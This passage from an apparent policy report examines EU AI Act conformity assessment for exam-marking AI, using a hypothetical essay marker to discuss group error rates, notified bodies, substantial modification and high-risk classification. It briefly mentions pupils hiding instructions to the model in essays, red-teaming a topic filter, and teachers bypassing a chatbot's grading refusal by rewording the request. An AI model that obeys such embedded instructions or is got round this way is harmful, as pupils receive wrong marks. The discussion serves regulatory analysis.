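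Article 15 also requires the vendor to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. If the software keeps learning from examiners' corrections, the vendor must reduce the risk that biased marks feed back into later ones. Under Article 17, the vendor's management system must include written procedures for testing before, during and after development, for how often testing takes place, and for managing modifications. Where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement, the procedures must describe how the vendor will meet it by other means. The vendor could buy a filter from a supplier of ready-made guardrails, but it would still have to run the management system itself.

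### How a good average can hide a bad result

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app advertised as detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a useless program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. An essay marker can similarly have high overall accuracy while marking a small group of pupils badly.

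Suppose the authority marks 10,000 essays, 9,500 in the majority language and 500 in the minority language. A mark counts as wrong if it differs by more than two points out of 20 from the mark two experienced examiners agree on. Suppose also that examiners correct every wrong mark that reaches them. All the figures are invented.

| | Majority language | Minority language | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
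| Essays | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong marks from the model | 285 (3%) | 120 (24%) | 405 (4.05%) |
| Wrong marks caught by the confidence threshold | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| Wrong marks that reach pupils | 85 (0.9%) | 90 (18%) | 175 (1.75%) |

The overall error rate is an average weighted by group size, 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 24% = 4.05%. A vendor that set itself a 5% limit for all essays together would pass, even though the model gets 24% of minority-language essays wrong.

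The confidence threshold improves the headline figure further, cutting overall errors by more than half. But it catches 70% of the wrong marks in the majority language and only 25% in the minority language, because in this example the model is often confident when it misjudges a minority-language essay. Both groups get fewer wrong marks, but pupils writing in the minority language go from being 8 times as likely as other pupils to get one to about 20 times as likely.

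A small test could easily miss this. If the vendor tested the model on 400 essays with the same mix of languages, only 20 would be in the minority language. With a true error rate of 24%, the model would usually mark between two and nine of those 20 wrongly, giving a measured rate of 10% to 45%. The vendor would need to include many more minority-language essays than a proportional sample would contain. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend that providers document how they chose their test data and estimated the uncertainty in their results. They also warn that poor performance on overlapping groups can go unnoticed. In this example, such a group might be dyslexic pupils who write in the minority language.

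Annex IV addresses the problem by requiring the documentation to include accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. Article 13 is weaker because it requires the instructions for use to include performance by group only "when appropriate". A vendor might therefore record the 24% in a file that authorities can request and argue that its customer did not need to know, though that argument would be hard to defend in a bilingual region.

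Under Article 42(1), if the provider has trained and tested the system on data reflecting the setting where customers will use it, the law also presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirement in Article 10(4). The Act has no similar presumption for systems that include a filter.

### From legal requirements to tests

Researchers have begun to publish lists of checks based on the Act's requirements. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the requirements under eleven headings and matches them to 66 verification activities. Of these, 53 are controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and 13 are tests, which measure how the system behaves.

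One control in the list checks that the system can hand over to a human when it fails, and the essay marker's confidence threshold would probably satisfy it. But a separate test examines whether the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the marks it rates at 0.8 are right. The essay marker might pass this test in the majority language but fail it in the minority language. The list also includes fairness metrics across protected groups, and it includes red-teaming, which could show how easily pupils can get nonsense past the topic filter.

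Buscemi and colleagues describe their list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. They tried it at Scania, a Swedish manufacturer, on software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles, so applying it to exam marking is an extrapolation. The list also gives a vendor tests to run but no passing scores.

The most serious difficulty for the view that providers should prove their own compliance is the lack of agreed thresholds. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) examine how regulators can learn from applying the Act. They report no consensus on what score for bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability counts as compliance in a given setting, and they expect much of conformity assessment to depend on expert judgement. One co-author works at the European AI Office.

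Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about accuracy. They say a provider has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result to accept. Each choice involves a judgement about which harms matter most. Essay-marking software is equally inaccurate whether it gives a weak pupil two extra points or takes two points from a strong pupil, but the second error could make someone lose a place at school. A provider that compares the software with human examiners still has to choose between the average examiner and the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that harmonised standards will settle such choices.

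So the essay marker's vendor will set its own pass mark and declare that its product meets it. Critics can fairly question what such proof is worth. The best answer is that a written pass mark gives other people something to challenge. If the vendor records that it accepted an error rate of 5% across all essays and set no separate limit for each language, a market surveillance authority can object to that decision. The authority has much less to object to if the vendor records only that the product has a confidence threshold. A provider that fails to meet the high-risk requirements can also be fined up to €15 million, or more if it is a large company.

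### What the authority has to do itself

The regional authority would have duties of its own even if the vendor had proved everything. Under Article 26, the authority must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If schools in the minority-language area send faint scans of handwritten essays, the authority is responsible for improving them. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the software for human oversight, but the authority has to supply the examiners.

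If the authority has reason to think the system may present a risk even when examiners follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Even if the vendor built in an alarm or an automatic pause, the authority would still have to report the problem and arrange for people to mark the remaining essays in the middle of the exam season.

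Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They must state how long and how often they will use the system, and what they will do if pupils are harmed. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, using a questionnaire that the AI Office has to develop. If circumstances change, they must update the assessment.

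The provider can do some of this work. In similar cases, Article 27 lets a deployer rely on an earlier impact assessment, including one the provider carried out. But a provider selling across Europe is unlikely to know how many pupils in this region write in the minority language, or whether an appeal against a wrong mark would finish before the school year starts.

The authority's assessment also depends on the vendor's evidence. Article 27 requires deployers to take account of the information the provider supplies under Article 13, and Article 26 requires them to use it in any data protection impact assessment. If the instructions give the overall error rate of 1.75% but omit the 18%, the authority could complete both assessments conscientiously and still miss the main harm.

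### When a change needs a new assessment

Software changes often, and vendors tend to add guardrails after something has gone wrong. An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose is a substantial modification. It requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current customer will use the modified system.

Suppose pupils discover they can hide instructions to the model in their essays, and the vendor adds a filter to block them. If the original documentation does not mention such a filter, the change is unplanned. The filter would improve resistance to manipulation, which Article 15 requires. But if it also mistook minority-language phrases for hidden instructions and rejected honest essays, it would make the system less accurate for the pupils who wrote them. The vendor cannot know whether the filter affects compliance without testing the system again.

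The definition of substantial modification requires only that compliance is "affected", not that it gets worse. Read literally, this would cover a filter that only improved the system, so a vendor might need a new assessment for almost every worthwhile safety fix. A narrower reading that counts only changes that put compliance in doubt seems more practical. The Act does not settle which reading applies, and *MARLA*, by Buscemi and colleagues, lists substantial modification among the basic questions that regulators still need to resolve.

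A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Other systems probably get similar treatment, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the original assessment. For instance, the vendor could document that it may move the confidence threshold anywhere between 0.75 and 0.9.

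A provider cannot simply reserve the right to make improvements. Annex IV requires a detailed description of planned changes, the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, and test reports that cover those changes. The instructions for use must also describe the planned changes. A provider that plans a change must therefore still prove that it complies, but must do so earlier.

The authority should also be careful about changing the system itself. If its IT staff put another filter in front of the essay marker and this counts as a substantial modification, the authority replaces the vendor as provider of that system under Article 25. It would then need to carry out the conformity assessment.

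Under a different test for older products, a version first sold before 2 December 2027 loses its exemption when its design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the 2026 amendment does not specify whether a significant change means the same as a substantial modification, and it contains no exception for changes that make the system safer.

This could discourage improvements. A vendor that first sold its essay marker in November 2027 might hesitate to add a major guardrail in 2028, because the new feature could subject the product to every duty at once, while leaving the weakness unfixed would not. The incentive to hold back is weaker for a product intended for public authorities, because it must comply by August 2030 anyway.

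According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, a cautious vendor would include its expected guardrail changes in the original documentation and test each one in both languages before the first sale.

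## The case for independent assessment and what notified bodies can do

The vendor of the essay marker chooses its own test essays, sets its own pass mark and decides whether the product has passed. Since the Commission proposed this arrangement in 2021, critics have argued that a company should not judge its own system when the system's results can decide which school a pupil attends. They say an independent body should examine the evidence before the first sale.

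In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for outside assessment as the general rule for high-risk AI, because nobody yet fully understood the risks. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, also criticised the reliance on self-assessment. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) argued that the draft Act left providers too much discretion over other people's rights. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) observed that providers would assess themselves in almost every Annex III case.

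### Why critics distrust self-assessment

The case for independent assessment starts with the vendor's financial incentives. Suppose the vendor learns in May that its model gets 24% of minority-language essays wrong, and the region expects delivery in June. Collecting more training essays would mean missing the exam season and perhaps losing the contract, while setting a single error limit across all essays would cost nothing. The staff who sign the test report may be honest and still convince themselves that the single limit is acceptable, because the Act leaves the choice to them.

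Nobody outside the company is well placed to correct its mistakes, because the test essays and the reasons for the confidence threshold stay with the vendor unless an authority asks for them. An independent assessor could ask for both before any pupil received a mark.

The vendor also bears little of the harm when its product fails. Customers harmed by a faulty product can complain and switch brands. Education authorities buy essay-marking software, but its errors harm pupils, who did not choose it and have no second mark to compare with their own. Edwards, a law professor, argued in a 2022 opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that the draft Act gave the people affected by AI almost no role. The final Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but a pupil must first suspect that her mark is wrong.

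### Why the legislature chose internal control

In recital 125 of the Act, the European Parliament and the Council explained that professional certifiers were experienced in product safety, and that AI systems outside regulated products carry different kinds of risk. They therefore limited outside assessment of these systems "at least in an initial phase". The Commission had reasoned similarly in its 2021 proposal, noting that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. It proposed combining self-assessment with strong enforcement after sale.

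The concern that notified bodies may lack relevant expertise is valid, but it applies to providers too. A notified body that has spent twenty years assessing pacemakers knows little about marking history essays. A six-person software company may never have measured bias across two languages, although it does know its own product.

Cost is a weaker objection if the Commission's early estimates were right. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Verification could double the bill but would still cost less than 5% of the system's value. The Commission made these estimates before anybody had assessed a system under the Act, so they may be far too low.

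The objection that outside assessment causes delay is harder to answer. A provider that uses a notified body must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides how to assess it. If pupils discovered during exam season that they could hide instructions in their essays, the vendor would have to wait for that decision before releasing a new filter. Supporters of outside assessment can reply that a hasty filter might reject honest essays, but some urgent fixes would still arrive late.

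Enforcement after sale, the other half of the Commission's approach, depends on an authority having a reason to investigate. Under Article 77, as the European Parliament and Council amended it in 2026, a national equality body can obtain a vendor's documentation where its work requires it, but only through the market surveillance authority. Pupils may already have lost their places by the time it does.

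### What a notified body does under Annex VII

A notified body must be independent of the provider and must not have helped design the system it assesses. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure notified bodies follow, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged. The table compares that procedure with internal control.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
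|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider checks its own | The notified body approves or rejects it |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines its own | The notified body examines it, with full access to the data sets where relevant and necessary |
| Testing | The provider relies on tests already in the file | The notified body can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it |
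| Access to the model | No outsider has any | The notified body can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, as a last resort |
| Later changes | The provider decides whether it needs a new assessment | The notified body decides |
| Checks after approval | Annex VI requires no repeat | The notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again |

A notified body may request access to the model only after it has exhausted every other reasonable way of verifying conformity and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. Trade secrets and intellectual property remain legally protected. The notified body would seldom need such access to assess a system that marks essays, since it could learn most of what matters by submitting essays and comparing the marks.

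Suppose the Act required a notified body to assess the bilingual region's essay marker. The assessor would see from the file that the vendor had tested it on 400 essays, only 20 of them in the minority language. She could order a larger test, and if the vendor's second test was no better, the notified body would have to run one itself. It would probably find both the 24% error rate in the model and the 18% that gets past the confidence threshold.

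The assessor would then face the same difficulty as the vendor, because there is no official limit for judging whether 18% is too high. Unlike the vendor, though, she would not lose a sale by refusing the certificate. If she refuses it, she must give detailed reasons, and if the fault lies in the training data, the vendor must retrain the model, not just add another filter, before it can apply again.

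In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) emphasise audits after approval. They argue that a single inspection is not enough for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque, because performance can decline in use and bias can grow. An assessor therefore also needs to know how the company handles unexpected behaviour, and must return to check whether it follows its own procedures. They find that Annex VII largely meets these needs, while Annex VI, with its one-time check, has no equivalent. All four researchers work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vets certifiers, so their confidence in supervised certification is unsurprising, but their comparison of the two annexes is accurate.

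### How little of this reaches education

AI systems that mark exams stay under internal control, so this procedure does not apply to them. In recital 43 of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council state that the designation codes for Annex III systems currently cover only biometrics.

The codes are in the new Annex XIV. Eleven cover AI in regulated products, and three cover biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Another eight describe technologies. One, AIH 0203, is for machine-learning systems that process text, which would fit many essay-marking systems. But a technology code works alongside a product or biometric code, and education has neither. A certifier could therefore prove that it understands text-processing AI and still have no power to certify an exam-marking system.

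In the same amendment, the legislature strengthened outside assessment for AI in products. The Commission's draft would have let some manufacturers pass with an audit of the company alone, without an examination of the AI system, as Jacobs and colleagues warned before the Act was adopted. The final Article 43(3) requires both and adds the periodic audits from Annex VII. When product law requires a notified body to assess a lift with an AI safety component, that body now checks the manufacturer's procedures, its documentation and its conduct after approval, whereas a company can sell an AI exam marker without any such outside assessment beforehand.

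### Where exam proctoring falls

Remote proctoring is the education product closest to the biometric rules, because it watches faces. Its legal position depends on what each function does.

| Function | Position under the Act | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a candidate's face to an identity card | Outside the remote-identification entry if its sole purpose is to confirm identity | No |
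| Flagging a second voice or repeated glances away from the screen | High-risk under point 3 of Annex III | No |
| Searching a database of faces for known impersonators, without the candidate's active involvement | Probably remote identification, under point 1 | Yes, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards and chooses internal control |
| Inferring anxiety or guilt from a candidate's face | Banned in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons | No assessment can make it lawful |

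Software that watches behaviour can differ only slightly from software that infers emotion. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices give the example of software that tracks students' eyes during an online exam. The ban does not cover it if it only records where they look, for instance to detect forbidden notes, but using emotion recognition to infer whether students are interested or attentive is illegal. A vendor could make an existing eye-tracker illegal by adding a "stress score", even if the camera and most of the code stayed the same.

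Annex XIV contains a code for emotion recognition, so a notified body may one day certify such systems for other settings, but an education institution still could not use them to infer its students' emotions. The proctoring functions that it can use will mostly have been assessed only by their providers.

### Few designations and a new role for the Commission

To become a notified body, a certifier usually starts by getting accredited, which means that a national accreditation body attests to its competence. A public authority must then designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states. The *Notification* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, explains that only bodies that have completed this process may carry out conformity assessments for others under the Act.

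As of late 2026, very few bodies appear to have been designated, and there may be none. BSI (2026), a British certification group, announced on 24 March that it had obtained temporary accreditation in the Netherlands for biometric AI. DEKRA, a German testing company, also obtained Dutch accreditation for biometric AI and called itself the first laboratory accredited under the Act. Neither accreditation amounts to designation. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027, once the EU and its member states had adopted the necessary implementing rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the Commission must publish and maintain the official list, including the activities each body may perform.

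The 2026 amendment also gives the Commission a role in assessing systems before sale. Under Article 75(1e), its AI Office is responsible for assessing the high-risk systems it supervises that need third-party assessment. These are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can withdraw the task at once from a body that performs badly.

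This arrangement partly answers the complaint that certifiers depend on the companies they judge. Under the ordinary procedure, the provider chooses and pays a notified body. Under this one, the provider still pays, but it applies to the Commission, which assigns the work. The change does not affect how exam-marking systems are assessed before sale.

The AI Office could matter much more to schools after a product is sold. If a large AI company sold an exam-marking system built on its own model, the Office could order access to the system, inspect the company's premises, and appoint independent experts and auditors to help. An outsider would then examine the product much as a notified body does, but only once pupils were already using it.

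### What a voluntary audit is worth

A vendor can still hire an outside auditor, and some customers will want it to. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company that offers an "Attestation of Conformity" for AI, says its voluntary certificate does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or allow a customer to use the CE marking. The company also says that AI in higher risk classes needs verification by a notified body. That is true of many regulated products and some biometric systems, but wrong for exam marking. A head teacher who read this claim could easily assume that someone independent had approved the school's software.

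A voluntary certificate creates no presumption of conformity, but it can serve as evidence. The vendor can include the auditor's test results in its technical documentation, where a market surveillance authority may find them more persuasive than the vendor's own. When authorities set a fine, Article 99 requires them to consider the technical and organisational measures the company took. A serious outside test might count in the company's favour, though it would not excuse a breach.

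The buyer can get more from an audit than the law provides. The bilingual region could require in its tender that an auditor of its choice test the marker on 1,000 minority-language essays before the first payment. The auditor would answer to the region, and the region could reject a product that the vendor had lawfully declared compliant. A large education authority has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a single school usually does not.

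### The PIP breast implants

A notorious failure of European certification shows how little an independent assessor may see. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documentation, and the implants carried the CE marking throughout the fraud. An estimated 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants before French authorities stopped sales in 2010.

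PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. It examined PIP's design documentation and audited its quality system, a procedure that closely resembles Annex VII. Between 1998 and 2008, it visited PIP's premises eight times. It announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland never examined the implants or the business records, which would have shown what PIP was buying.

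Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the bodies' liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

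The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices tightened the rules and requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and gives the notified body access to the company's premises, but does not mention unannounced visits. A dishonest AI vendor could submit a safer version of its model for assessment and sell schools a cheaper one.

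Such a fraud would be easier to catch than PIP's. An inspector had to obtain an implant and analyse its contents, whereas an assessor with a school's login could submit a thousand essays to the live product and compare the marks with those in the file. Annex VII permits additional tests during audits but does not require them, so a notified body that wanted to please its client could omit them. According to Jacobs and colleagues, scholars have particularly criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers. The PIP case supports that criticism but gives little support to internal control, because a company that deceived its certifier for years would have been very unlikely to expose its own fraud.

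### Capacity under the medical device rules

Medical devices also provide the best evidence on whether Europe could find enough assessors. The 2017 medical device regulation made every existing notified body apply again for designation under stricter criteria. Progress was slow. *EC Unveils First Notified Body Designation Under IVDR* (Brennan, 2019) reported that DEKRA had become only the third body designated under the regulation in August 2019, more than two years after the law entered into force. The related regulation on diagnostic tests got its first designated body that October.

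A backlog of applications followed. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 under the new device rules and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to Commission figures published in January 2023. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were still due to be replaced, most of them by May 2024. The EU responded in March 2023 by extending the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

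Part of the backlog came from the size of the existing market, and the market for exam software is far smaller. The AI Act nevertheless starts with fewer experienced assessors. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported a warning from the medical-device bodies that a shortage could "massively hinder" AI regulation. Their association has many members, and Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) includes certifiers from France, Hungary, Greece and Norway. But these members specialise in medical devices and already have a backlog in that field.

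The European Parliament and Council tried to ease the shortage in the 2026 amendment. Notified bodies that already assess regulated products may also assess the AI in them if earlier checks on those bodies covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. New applicants can use a single procedure for both laws where the product law offers one. However, a body experienced in assessing surgical instruments may never have tested a language model. In its position paper on the draft, BSI (2026) cautioned that reusing old certificates should not override the Act's own requirements, and pointed to the duty in Annex VII to run adequate tests.

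Under Article 43(6), the Commission must consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity before it can require them to assess AI systems that mark exams. It would also have to add an education code to Annex XIV. Until it does, certifiers are unlikely to train or hire specialists in exam marking, so the lack of capacity could remain a reason not to add the code.

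## Whether design choices can keep a system out of the high-risk class

A vendor can lawfully avoid the conformity assessment by selling a system that is not high-risk. Classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. Design has some influence, because what a product can do affects what its vendor can plausibly claim it is for, but nothing in the Act puts an exam-marking system in a lower class for having effective guardrails.

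The most detailed guidance on which systems count as high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, though Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, expected one by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

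### A practice tutor and a placement tool

Suppose an AI maths tutor for fourteen-year-olds sets exercises, explains mistakes, and adjusts the difficulty of the next exercise to how the pupil did, but records no grades. The European Commission would not class this tutor as high-risk. In the Commission's view, the Annex III entry on evaluating learning outcomes covers only systems that contribute to summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification. The tutor provides only formative assessment, which helps pupils improve as they learn.

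Suppose the vendor also sells the tutor for deciding which pupils join the advanced class next year. The model and the exercises are the same, but the product now assesses the level of education a pupil can access, a use listed separately in Annex III. It is therefore high-risk, even if teachers can override its recommendations.

The table applies the Commission's draft to several versions of the tutor.

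| What the vendor sells the tutor for | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Practice at school, with hints and feedback but no grades | Not high-risk |
| Practice that pupils choose to do at home, with no recognised certificate | Not high-risk |
| Suggesting courses to pupils, for their own use, based on their interests | Not high-risk |
| Practice, plus end-of-unit grades that teachers use in final marks | High-risk |
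| Placing pupils in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |

Leaving out the gradebook supports the vendor's claim that the tutor is only for practice. But it would not be enough if the vendor's website recommended the weekly scores as a basis for school reports, because a system's intended purpose includes the uses its provider describes in sales material.

Under the Commission's draft, adaptive tutors that grade each exercise and use the grade to pick the next unit are not high-risk. Yet they seem to fit the wording of Annex III, which covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". The Commission's reading makes sense, since a badly chosen exercise does far less harm than a wrong final mark. But a vendor that relies on it should know that the draft is not binding and is narrower than the wording of the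 law.

Member states run their own school systems, but the Commission says this does not affect whether an AI system is classified as high-risk. A ministry therefore could not declare an AI system that marks exams low-risk in its own country.

### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system listed in Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk class if it meets at least one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The rationale for all four is that the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive and says providers must read each condition narrowly.

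It also says that there is no separate test of how much risk the system poses. A vendor therefore can't claim the exemption by showing that its filter stops 99.9% of faulty marks from reaching pupils, because the exemption depends on what task the system performs. The Commission could add a condition by delegated act, but none of the present four depends on how well a guardrail works.

The exemption for narrow procedural tasks could cover a university's use of AI to sort applications by the level of course applied for, or to flag duplicates. It would no longer apply if the software ranked the applicants or labelled some documents as more useful than others, since both involve a value judgement. The Commission also gives the example of a tool that calculates a pupil's final grade as a weighted average of earlier marks. If the tool only applies a fixed formula, it may not be an AI system, because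 the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its output.

A system may fall outside the high-risk class if it improves work that a person has already completed. For example, a teacher writes an exam, and software points out grammatical errors, ambiguous questions and inconsistencies with the marking scheme. The teacher decides what to change, and the difficulty of the exam stays the same. Software that reviewed a finished essay mark and changed it from 11 to 14 would not qualify, because the improvement must not alter anyone's rights or legal position.

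**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** Recital 53 of the Act gives the example of finding anomalies in a teacher's grading. If a teacher who has always given high marks for an assignment suddenly gives low ones for similar work, the software can flag the change for a person to investigate. The teacher must already have finished marking, and the software may not propose a new mark. These conditions would probably exclude an essay marker sold as "quality assurance" that marks every script again and reports where it disagrees with the teacher.

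A college could use AI for preparatory tasks, such as translating and indexing application documents or suggesting questions for an adult learner's interview based on their previous education and work. The software can give the interviewer general information, but once it recommends a level for a particular learner, its output is part of the assessment.

These exemptions help companies that sell office software to schools but offer very little to a company that sells automated marking, because the mark is the output that influences the decision.

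### Why profiling removes the exemption

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance, interests, reliability or behaviour.

The European Commission expects the education systems listed in the AI Act to profile learners often, for example by predicting how a student will progress. Its clearest example is a system that assigns children to public schools using their home address, siblings' schools and other personal characteristics. The Commission regards this as profiling even if the city sees it as an administrative task, so the system cannot be exempted from the high-risk class. Sorting people by age alone would not necessarily be profiling, which requires some prediction,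 assessment or judgement about the person.

The profiling rule applies only to systems listed in Annex III. For example, the Commission describes a learning companion for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD that adapts the pace and format of lessons to each child. This almost certainly involves profiling, but the Commission places the companion outside the high-risk class because it is not intended to determine grades or assess learning. A vendor should therefore check whether its product is on the list before asking whether it profiles anyone.

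Two of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with its own account of profiling. In one, a proctor suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this system as an improvement to completed human work. But the system evaluates a student's behaviour using personal data, which looks like profiling, and it is hard to see a suspicion as completed work. A proctoring company would be unwise to build a product around this example before the final version comes out.

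A system may also lose the exemption if it evaluates the people who make the decisions. In a recruitment example, the Commission denies the exemption to software that looks for unusual hiring decisions, because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool that detects changes in a teacher's grading keeps its exemption even though it too tracks one person's work over time, possibly because it only compares marks and does not judge the teacher. If so, a vendor could lose the exemption by adding a reliability score for each teacher.

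### Splitting the system or adding a teacher

Suppose a company divides its admissions software into three programs. The first extracts grades from transcripts, the second scores personal statements, and the third combines the results into a ranking. On its own, the first program might count as performing a narrow procedural task, but the European Commission would treat all three as one high-risk system because together they materially influence who is admitted. Its stated aim is to stop providers from avoiding classification through system design. The same approach applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

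A component can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and its output does not influence the decision. A translation tool that a university also uses for its newsletters might qualify. Putting components on different servers or selling them under different names would not help them qualify.

Requiring a person to approve the output would not keep a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission says that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring such involvement. It can matter only as evidence that the software's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the software improves work a person has already finished. Software that proposes an essay mark for a teacher to confirm is still evaluating the essay. The Act also already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd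 if the same feature took them out of the class.

### Terms of use and technical limits

General-purpose chatbots can mark essays even if nobody designed them to, so a supplier might try to avoid the high-risk class by writing "not for use in grading" in its terms of service. The European Commission says this is not enough if the supplier's examples, marketing or positioning promote grading. For example, a chatbot would be high-risk if its supplier banned exam marking in the terms but ran an advertisement showing a teacher using it to mark exams.

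If the supplier presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of its intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. To keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class, the supplier has to describe the limits on its use clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

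The supplier could object that failing to mention a use does not mean intending it. The Act separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, yet the draft guidelines treat some foreseeable uses as part of that purpose. But if leaving a use unmentioned were enough to avoid the high-risk class, suppliers would have a reason to be vague. A company could sell its chatbot to schools across Europe without mentioning exams and leave customers to discover that it can mark them. The final guidelines, or eventually a court, will have to settle how far the supplier's duty to exclude such uses goes.

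The Commission gives no specific rule on technical limits. If a chatbot refuses to award marks when a teacher uploads exam scripts, it is harder to use for grading, and the written exclusion of that use is more credible. Such a guardrail could help keep a general system out of the high-risk class by supporting a consistent description of what the product is for. This is probably the best case for design. A refusal that teachers could bypass by asking for "feedback out of 20" would support that description much less, especially if the company knew about the workaround and kept selling the product to exam boards.

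### What an exempt provider still owes

A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) avoids the conformity assessment, but must document its reasoning before the product goes on sale. According to the European Commission, the document should cover:

- the system's intended purpose;
- why the system falls within Annex III;
- which of the four conditions applies, and why;
- why the system does not profile anyone.

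A market surveillance authority can request this document at any time. The provider must also register the system in the EU database, where the Commission encourages buyers to look it up. The 2026 amendment kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. The provider no longer has to summarise its grounds for claiming the exemption, so a school can see which condition the provider relies on but not the argument for it.

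Nobody approves the exemption in advance. Authorities can reassess the classification later, order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them. A provider that misjudges the classification could therefore have to produce test results and technical documentation for a product that schools already use.

The exemption also releases the school from the duties of a high-risk deployer. A public school that uses an exempt tool, for example, will not have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

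The practice tutor needs neither the document nor the registration, because it is not in Annex III. Its vendor would still be sensible to record why it falls outside the list, in case an authority reads the list differently.

### Who becomes the provider when the purpose changes

A product that is not high-risk when its vendor releases it can become high-risk when a customer puts it to a different use. If a school configures a general chatbot to mark final exams, the school becomes the provider under Article 25, and the chatbot company stops being the provider of that particular system.

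The Act is less clear about a teacher who pastes thirty essays into a chatbot and copies the suggested marks into the gradebook. The teacher has not changed the software, but the school may have allowed a new use. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain when a change of use makes a system high-risk.

Before the 2026 amendment, the original supplier already had a general duty to cooperate with the new provider. The European Parliament and Council have now specified what help the supplier must give, including documentation and access for testing, and set the same fines for breaching this duty as for breaching the provider's own obligations. This is an improvement for a school that has to test someone else's model, because the school needs to know, for instance, whether the supplier has already found that the model marks second-language writers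 too harshly.

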